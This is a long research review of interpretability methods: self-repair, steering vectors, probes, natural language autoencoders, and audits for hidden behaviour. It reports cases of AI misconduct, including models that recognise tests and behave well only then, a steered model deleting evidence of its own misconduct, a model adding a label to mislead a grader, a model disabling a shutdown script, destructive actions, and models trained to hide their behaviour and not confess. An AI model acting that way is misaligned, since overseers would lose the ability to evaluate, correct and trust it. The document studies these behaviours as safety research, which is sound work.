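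According to McKenzie, physicists have often succeeded by looking for an intermediate scale at which new units appear and interact only weakly. Features and circuits might be such units, but so far superposition makes features interfere with one another, and a single weight in an early layer can influence almost everything that follows. McKenzie also notes that physicists understood heat on a large scale before they understood atoms. Interpretability researchers have to start with the small-scale parts and work towards a large-scale description.

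Good laws may not be enough to predict the weather far ahead, because small errors in the starting conditions grow. Forecasters therefore run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and report probabilities. A language model adds each token it produces to its input, so small differences can also grow over a long answer. A high-level description that predicts the model's next sentence might therefore fail to predict the end of its argument.

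### Brains and self-repair

Psychologists can study memory or anger without examining individual neurons. People lose neurons all the time without noticing, and after an injury other parts of the brain can sometimes take over from the damaged ones. Similar resilience in artificial neural networks would suggest that their behaviour doesn't depend much on particular parts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found what looks like resilience in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before, and some of the later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored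 about 70% of the lost score, so if removing a layer's contribution should have lowered the right answer's score by 10 points, the score actually fell by about 3.

Surprisingly, the model learned this without having random parts of it switched off during training, a technique engineers sometimes use that forces a network to develop backups.

The 70% figure is only an average. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several families of models, using text from the models' training data. The amount of repair varied greatly between heads and between prompts, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They describe a rule that all late heads are 70% repaired as "immediately falsified".

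Rushing and Nanda also traced perhaps 30% of the repair to rescaling, which doesn't involve backups. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including the other evidence for the right answer.

More recent work suggests that much of the rest isn't really repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models as they judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal from these neurons, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution E of most of the later parts they examined followed a straight line:

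E = own + γλ

In this formula, "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ measures how strongly the part responds to the signal. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model the part contributes −2, so it works against the verdict. When the researchers remove the signal, it contributes +1. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to compensate for the missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

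Neural networks may also contain real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers identified as backups for the heads that name the indirect object. These eight rank near the bottom for importance when researchers remove one head at a time from the intact model, but near the top once the three main heads are gone.

Self-repair gives one reason to favour higher-level descriptions. If behaviour often survives the loss of a part, statements about the behaviour are more stable than statements about the part, and judging parts by removing them can easily mislead a researcher. Garg and Beck cite a similar result from Vedang Lad and colleagues, in which deleting or swapping middle layers left 72% to 95% of a model's predictions unchanged.

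These results are also evidence against ignoring the parts altogether. Between 5% and 28% of the predictions did change, and the repair in McGrath and colleagues' model was incomplete. Predicting which ones will change requires knowing how the compensation works. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of a part's response from the weights alone, which no summary of the model's behaviour would have revealed. A developer who removes a dangerous skill by deleting its main components would also want to know whether there were backups. On balance, single components are still worth studying, although self-repair is a good reason to distrust simple claims about them.

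### What complete access changes

Psychologists have little choice but to work at a high level, so their example is less relevant to neural networks than it seems. They can't record every neuron in a living brain or return a person to exactly the same state to repeat an experiment. Researchers who study networks can do the equivalent of both, which McGrath and colleagues describe as almost the opposite of the usual situation in causal research. With similar access, psychologists might work at a lower level.

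Access to a system's internals is not always enough to understand it, as neuroscientists have found with a much simpler machine. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it perfectly and record the state of every transistor and wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

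In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, because they carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that this game happened to need and the others didn't. A researcher who concluded from such a result that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be badly wrong.

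An analysis of the wiring was also misleading because it sorted the transistors into several types, when physically the chip has only one. The apparent types reflected the circuits the transistors belonged to.

Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out using registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording found real patterns in the data, but their methods didn't recover this hierarchy.

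Jonas and Kording's result is a reason to doubt that enough low-level data will explain a network, but it doesn't favour dispositions or statistical summaries. The methods missed the concepts of registers, adders and gates, which are intermediate descriptions of a mechanism and much closer to circuits than to personas. Jonas and Kording also say that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of playing a whole game. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this by writing prompts that differ in only one respect.

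### Software

The chip had a hierarchy to find because engineers had built one into it. Software adds more layers, also by design. A programmer writes in a language whose rules define what each instruction does, and a compiler translates the instructions for a particular chip. The programmer can ignore the chip because other people have worked hard to make it follow the language's rules.

Even this separation sometimes fails. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells, which disturbed the charge in the cells holding that data. The rules of the programming language can't explain this, but engineers knew which rule the hardware had broken and could try to make it hold again.

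Training doesn't impose such rules on networks, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as grown rather than built. Training changes any weight in whatever way reduces the loss, even if the change makes a late layer depend on an accidental detail of an early one.

An experiment by Subramanian and colleagues shows how much the weights can depend on one another. They tried to improve OLMo-1B's accuracy on school science questions, which started at 61%. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights, accuracy fell to 26%, about the same as guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same part of the network raised it to 64%. An important setting in a well-designed program is usually convenient to adjust, but here the weights that seemed most important were among the worst to adjust by themselves.

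Networks do have a few designed boundaries. Text enters and leaves as tokens, layers pass information through the residual stream, and a mixture of experts has separate experts. These boundaries divide the computation structurally, but they don't give each part a job that a person could name. Researchers can train a model to have more separation, as OpenAI's team did by setting most of the weights to zero, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

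The comparison with software therefore gives both sides only limited support. Programmers can stop at source code because somebody wrote it first. Researchers who look for a network's source code may be looking for something that never existed, and those who prefer a summary can't assume that anyone made the lower levels conform to it.

### Systems that can only be run

The essay that quotes Beckage and colleagues uses their work in a broader argument against low-level interpretability. The argument depends on computational irreducibility. Some calculations have shortcuts. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, a person can do 99 additions or use the formula 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050. Astronomers have models that give the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every step in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn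 its future state is to let it run.

The argument has four steps:

1. Ecosystems are often irreducible, because they have many interacting parts, their niches are hard to specify in advance and new kinds of situation keep arising.
2. Advanced AI systems and their environments will probably resemble ecosystems in these ways.
3. Nobody will then be able to predict in detail what such a system will do by studying its internal parts. Running it will be the most efficient method.
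4. Safety plans should therefore rely on simple, coarse models, such as those of game theory, which can make reliable predictions of limited scope.

The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. This European programme, with a budget of about $1.6 billion, set out to simulate the brain from its parts. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested that this was premature, and the essay describes the project as a failure.

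That example doesn't transfer well to interpretability. The project's researchers were trying to build a simulation and lacked most of the data they needed to make it accurate. Interpretability researchers can run the network itself, so they already have a perfect simulation and are trying to understand it.

The second step is also only a plausible comparison. Nobody has proved that large language models are irreducible in the relevant sense, and at least some of their behaviour can be predicted using shortcuts. For example, OpenAI's researchers used the bracket circuit to predict an error that ordinary models also made.

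A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection. People can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers who study an AI system's parts in detail might find one that checks whether the system is still in a test environment. This would tell them something important about its future conduct, even if they couldn't predict any particular action. The essay's author agreed that running a system is the best way to get detailed predictions, and was somewhat less pessimistic about learning coarse facts from its internals.

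The argument is also little help in choosing a coarse model. If a system is irreducible, most simplified descriptions of it will fail, including most descriptions in terms of representations or dispositions. A few will have closure for a few questions, and researchers have to find out which. Irreducibility matters only for untried prompts, because running the model on any one prompt takes little compute.

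The table shows how far each system meets the conditions that make a higher-level description work or a lower-level one easy to study.

| Condition | Gas | Weather | Brain | Software | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging hides the individual parts | yes | yes for molecules, no for storms | partly | no | for average loss, but not for every weight or behaviour |
| Large and small scales are separate | yes | yes for molecules, only partly for clouds | partly | yes, by design | not in general, as far as anyone knows |
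| People know the higher-level laws | yes | yes | only a few | yes, because people wrote them | for average loss, but not for most behaviour |
| Designers built interfaces between levels | no | no | no | yes | only a few, such as tokens and layers |
| Researchers can read and change every part | no | no | no | yes | yes |

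## How well models can be predicted and steered from an intermediate level

Comparisons with gases or brains can suggest which level of description to try, but only experiments on language models can show how well that level works for them. One of the best-known experiments took place in September 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

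Developers often test a model by inventing a situation that tempts it to misbehave. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well only for that reason. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 prompts of this kind. In one, the model had a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on these prompts, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it might be in a test. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time.

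To find out whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour, the researchers looked for directions in activation space that represented the suspicion. They took some from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found others by subtracting the activations for one short text from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model responded.

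Suppressing each of the tested directions on the 100 prompts made the model voice its suspicion less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, though this second effect varied between tests.

| Test | Voiced suspicion before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 prompts about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
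| Prompts about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 prompts, most directions gave a rate between 0 and 5%. When the researchers disturbed the model along ten random features at the same strength, it never misbehaved, so the strength of the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

The researchers did this without tracing a circuit, which is a success for work at the level of representations. But the 8–9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its directions also encoded something about ethics. In one steered response, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. That is unusual even for a model that misbehaves, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

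The same features were much worse at predicting behaviour than at changing it. Using an earlier version of the model, the researchers collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts and checked whether the activity of four suspicion features separated good responses from bad ones. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. If a description in terms of suspicion were closed, meaning that nothing it left out affected the behaviour, the features' activity would have been enough to separate the responses. Changing behaviour on the tested prompts is evidence that a direction is a useful variable, but it doesn't show that the description is complete.

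In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's outputs express suspicion of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

Directions can also represent more lasting traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which researchers can extract automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Each vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that don't. Developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait, as in representation engineering. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions,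 and combined them by vector arithmetic.

One reason to monitor personas is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace much of this change to persona-like features. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as background to its work on hidden behaviour.

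Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also starts giving malicious advice, is one of the better arguments for describing models in terms of dispositions. A single persona could produce both behaviors, while a list of separate skills gives no reason to expect them together. The persona feature doesn't explain why training on insecure code strengthened it, which matters to developers who want to predict which training data will cause trouble.

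### Comparing steering with simpler methods

Steering has to compete with simply asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods for steering and detection on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steering task was to bring a concept into the model's output, and the detection task was to recognise a concept from the activations.

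Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods based on representations were best for detection, including the difference between two averages that persona vectors use. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. A new method they introduced, which learns a single direction from weakly labelled examples, was competitive at both.

The result for sparse autoencoders is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines after all, in tests on Gemma-2-9B using material from several Stack Exchange forums. The ranking may therefore depend on the setup.

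The success of prompting weakens the case for steering as a general means of control, since a prompt doesn't require access to the model's activations. But if a model treats a situation as a likely test, a prompt saying that the situation is real may not change that. Anthropic's researchers were able to weaken this tendency directly by steering the model's activations.

### How steering fails

The results of steering vary with the prompt, the concept and the model, so no single failure rate applies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Even on prompts like those used to find the vector, some responses change strongly, some don't change, and some change in the wrong direction. Merely rephrasing the prompt often makes the results worse. At moderate strength, steering lowers a model's score on a broad test of knowledge by only a couple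 of percentage points, but at high strength the model's writing gets worse.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by what the activations look like:

- In 30% to 90% of failures, the activations for the prompt pointed away from the steering direction. The study takes this to mean that the model didn't represent the concept for that prompt, so there was nothing to strengthen.
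- In 10% to 27%, the model was in a "chaotic" state, where its computation was very sensitive to small disturbances and steering had almost no useful effect.

Inspecting a steering vector doesn't reliably show whether steering will fail. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) describes a case in which steering kept moving the activations the right way under difficult conditions, but the model's behaviour didn't change as intended. A direction can therefore have a consistent effect at one layer without controlling what the later layers do.

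Steering can also weaken a model's safety training as a side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. The vectors partly overlapped with the direction for refusal. Removing the overlap only partly restored the original level of safety, and steered models also refused more harmless requests.

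Steering a model towards honesty, the example that Zou and colleagues made famous, can have the surprising side effect of producing false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator a version of each model steered towards honesty, hoping that the steered model would admit to its hidden behaviour. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The steering vector seems to have made the models more willing to confess, which is different from making them honest.

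### What probes can predict

A probe only reads a property, so it avoids the side effects of steering. Sheshadri and colleagues mention probes that detect when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, is misbehaving. This is encouraging, but the researchers who trained the model knew what to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a test full of these thoughts but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

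The team also compared ordinary probes with probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder. One task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would cope better with messages unlike its training data, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. On the whole, the ordinary probes coped better. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget dangerous knowledge. This was a large part of why the team reduced its work on them.

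The comparison used questions researchers already knew to ask. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to think of harmful intent and collect examples of it. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought of, such as a hidden goal.

Further training can also make a model's activations unfamiliar to a probe. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to small models fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still held the information, since a simple transformation that rotated, stretched and shifted them completely restored the probes' accuracy. More generally, models that behave similarly can have different activations, so a method of reading activations that works for one model may not work for another.

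Dingeto's remedy is to train the model so that the description stays true of it. The training fits extra linear probes to recover chosen content from the activations, and it adjusts the model's weights to make that content easier to recover. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the presence of particular words as the content. New probes then scored 0.95 to 1.00 for 8 or 64 chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training, where 0.5 is chance. In the best version with 64 words, the model became only slightly worse at predicting text.

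This training is a little like a compiler, because it makes the lower level conform to a higher-level description. Extending it from particular words to honesty would be much harder, however. Someone would first need examples in which they knew whether the model was being honest.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. Google DeepMind's team used this written reasoning to work out why Gemini disabled a shutdown script. But the reasoning can omit things that influenced the model.

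To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a question with a suggested wrong answer, then ask again without the suggestion. If the answer changes, the suggestion mattered, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such influences in more natural conversations and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Anthropic had no good method for deciding when to trust a model's reasoning, and listed this as an open problem in 2025.

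### Translating activations into words

Natural language autoencoders are meant to reveal what a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close:

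score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average vector)

The researchers first train the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, because otherwise it produces nonsense. The finished versions score between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the text was no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the method to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspecting a test without saying so. The translations showed such signs in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

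Nobody can check these figures directly, because nobody knows what the model "really" believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect the belief. Measured suspicion rose when they steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like messages from ordinary users. The measure thus seems to track something real, but its absolute level means little. On one test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, measured suspicion was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

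Researchers can also steer a model by editing the translations. In one experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers took the translation of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout, and turned both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors made odd answers much more common. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

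### Whether the translations are faithful

A description can identify something without being accurate. Someone told to collect "the suitcase with the red ribbon" may find the right one even if its ribbon is orange. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection to the text these autoencoders produce. If the reconstructor recovers the right vector, the text contained enough information to identify it but may still be wrong about what the vector does.

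Experiments support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a closely related method by Chalnev. The method's translations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Dingeto tested individual claims in the explanations from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Rewording the whole explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the explanation's content words ruined it. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on the general topic, and an explanation can get many details wrong without lowering the score much.

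Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own, larger versions. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They sensibly recommend reading for repeated themes and checking important findings by other means. However, they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text the model had read. Claims about the model's motives might be less reliable, and there is usually nothing to check them against.

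More training doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that some abilities, such as revealing when a book was written, improved early and then declined, even while the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones.

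They also found good evidence that the translations contain real information. The model they studied, Qwen3-8B, was usually better at naming an essay writer's native language from translations of its activations, recorded as it read the essay, than from the essay itself. So the activations held information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A good explanation should also let us predict what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this from mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted in the models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

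They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the first model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

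The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need circuits or weights. Or the information may be there, and better tools would find it. They didn't allow steering or swapping activations, because that would have come too close to running the experiment, so their result doesn't count against interventions at the level of features. They also didn't test whether a circuit-based tool would have done better.

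### Finding hidden behaviour

Tools that read activations have done better when the task is to find something researchers have hidden in a model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on such tasks. In Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor had to discover why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The reason was that the model had learned to do whatever it believed its automatic grader favoured. With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the auditor found this answer 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

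AuditBench is a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

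| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and choosing how the model's reply begins | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used an extra model to write a wide variety of prompts, and none of them reads activations. Tools that do read activations were most useful on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

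Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain why hidden behaviour may be easier to find than the cause of a natural mistake. Narrow training leaves unusual concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, which the investigator can already see.

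### Audits of released models

Anthropic has also used these methods to examine models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three findings that began with activations translated into words.

| Model | Finding | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language because of faulty training data | the researchers found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers in the data |
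| Claude Opus 4.6 | It reported its own correct answer to a sum, 491, and ignored a tool that wrongly returned 492 | a graph of the influences between features agreed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It broke a rule against using macros and added a label denying it, apparently to mislead a grader | a related experiment on Opus 4.6 showed that hidden thoughts about rewards can affect answers |

For the sum, the researchers checked the higher-level description against a lower-level one, as Olah recommends. The translations suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and the graph showed which features carried it forward.

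Later audits have produced similar findings. Bazzani and Mossing describe translated activations in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are wrong. An observer who saw only the actions could easily have attributed them to carelessness.

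It is less clear how much the tools added in the published cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined four explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural language autoencoders, including those for the Russian answers and the ignored tool. They report that Claude Opus could have guessed each one from a description of the behaviour alone. But there may be other plausible guesses, and in the Russian case the translations gave the researchers a reason to search the training data for that particular fault.

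## Whether rare behaviour and guarantees require the lowest level

A model may do some things so rarely that nobody sees them before release, which leaves auditors nothing to examine. In an AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a short explanation will cover such cases. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could work with might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Shrinking a description a billionfold loses the edge cases that no simple rule covers, where risks often arise.

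Hendrycks and Hiscott use this as an argument against mechanistic interpretability, but it applies just as much to the representations they prefer. An honesty direction is a summary, as are personas, circuits and test scores. In a layer with 8,000 dimensions, the direction is a list of 8,000 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. Researchers calculate it from a small sample of prompts, and a rare exception would hardly affect it.

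A short description can be true for every input, though. If a sorting program is correct, "This program always puts the list in order" has no exceptions. "Network A computes the absolute value of x" has none either. The difficulty with a large model is finding out whether a description has exceptions.

### What testing can rule out

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one query out of a billion, and people send it a billion queries a day. The disaster will happen about once a day on average. A developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of p or more, with 95% confidence, needs enough trials N that a model with that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

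(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3 / p

For p = 10⁻⁹, that means about 3 billion trials without a failure. A million clean trials only rule out rates above about 3 in a million, and a rate just below that would still allow about 3,000 disasters a day.

Such a model handles three billion queries in only three days of use, so computing power isn't the only obstacle to running that many tests. Something has to judge every answer, and a judge that raises one false alarm per million answers would raise 3,000. The test queries must resemble real ones, and the model must not behave better because it detects a test. Developers can search for inputs that are likely to cause failures, which finds them faster than random testing. But if the search finds nothing, they still don't know how many failures it missed.

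Knowledge of a model's internals could reduce the number of trials needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about 3 million.

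The three conditions are an intermediate description, and multiplying their probabilities does not require the weights. But the estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If one query in a billion makes all three hold together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Each condition's own rate would rise by only about 0.1%, so measuring them separately would not reveal the mistake. People can therefore use an intermediate description to estimate very rare events, but only if they have good reason to think that nothing it leaves out makes its parts depend on one another.

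### The part that explanations leave out

Existing descriptions of language models leave out a lot. Researchers can measure how much by replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment that did this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model then performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

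Newer methods still fall short. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition of a much smaller model did about as badly on a similar measure, and natural language autoencoders miss a sizeable share of the variation in activations.

Another common measure makes explanations look better. Researchers replace a component with its average output, which lowers the model's performance, and then measure how much of the loss their explanation recovers. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant objects that most of the performance on this scale comes from easy things such as basic grammar, so even GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, is most of the way to GPT-4. The participant wants explanations to account for about 99% of GPT-4's performance because, by their rough calculation, an explanation that accounted for less than 98% might describe only what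 GPT-3.5 could also do.

One of the best explanations of a single component covers an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating certain words. The explanation recovers 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovers 30% to 40%.

The second participant doubts that 99% is necessary. The differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matter for safety may lie in a few places, which researchers could study directly. Some of the missing performance may also come from the test, because replacing one component gives later components activations they would not normally receive. But the participant accepts that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature would require something like 99.9%.

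Restoring even 99.9% of a network's performance is the wrong kind of standard for explaining very rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion queries has almost no effect on average performance, so an explanation could restore all measurable performance and still leave it out.

It also matters whether the missing part has structure or is just noise. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a simple linear formula could predict much of a sparse autoencoder's error from the original activations, so the error has some structure. The online discussion gives another reason to expect structure, which is that models have several neurons that respond to French text, and these can't all have the same function. Much of what each one contributes may be something the label "French" leaves out. The missing part could still be mostly ordinary knowledge that is too detailed for the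 dictionary of features, and none of this suggests that it is dangerous.

### How long a complete explanation would be

An explanation that covered the missing part would be very long. One estimate from an online forum is that, for a model with a trillion parameters, it would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The estimate assumes that human concepts could make the explanation at most 1,000 times shorter than the model, and that each word carries 10 bits of information. It also seems to count only one bit per parameter, since

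10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 bits per word = 10⁸ words

At 16 bits per parameter, a common way to store weights, the answer would be 1.6 billion words. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also requires a model rebuilt from the explanation to perform as well as the original would after 90% of its training, a higher standard than the roughly 10% in the experiments above.

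Reading 100 million words at 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would take more than three years. Automated explainers make this less of a problem. Language models can already label features, describe circuits and translate activations into text, and another model could search the results for whatever a researcher wants to know.

Accuracy then becomes the main difficulty, because nobody could check so much text by hand. Dingeto's tests suggested that an automated explanation can get many details wrong without scoring much worse. If the explainer is as capable as the model it explains, people also need a reason to trust the explainer.

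ARC would have an algorithm, rather than a person, read the explanation of a network and calculate whatever people wanted to know, such as the probability of a catastrophe. It expects that a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. The algorithm could provide the assurance people want from a complete account without anyone understanding the model.

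### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the rare ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use mechanistic explanations to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

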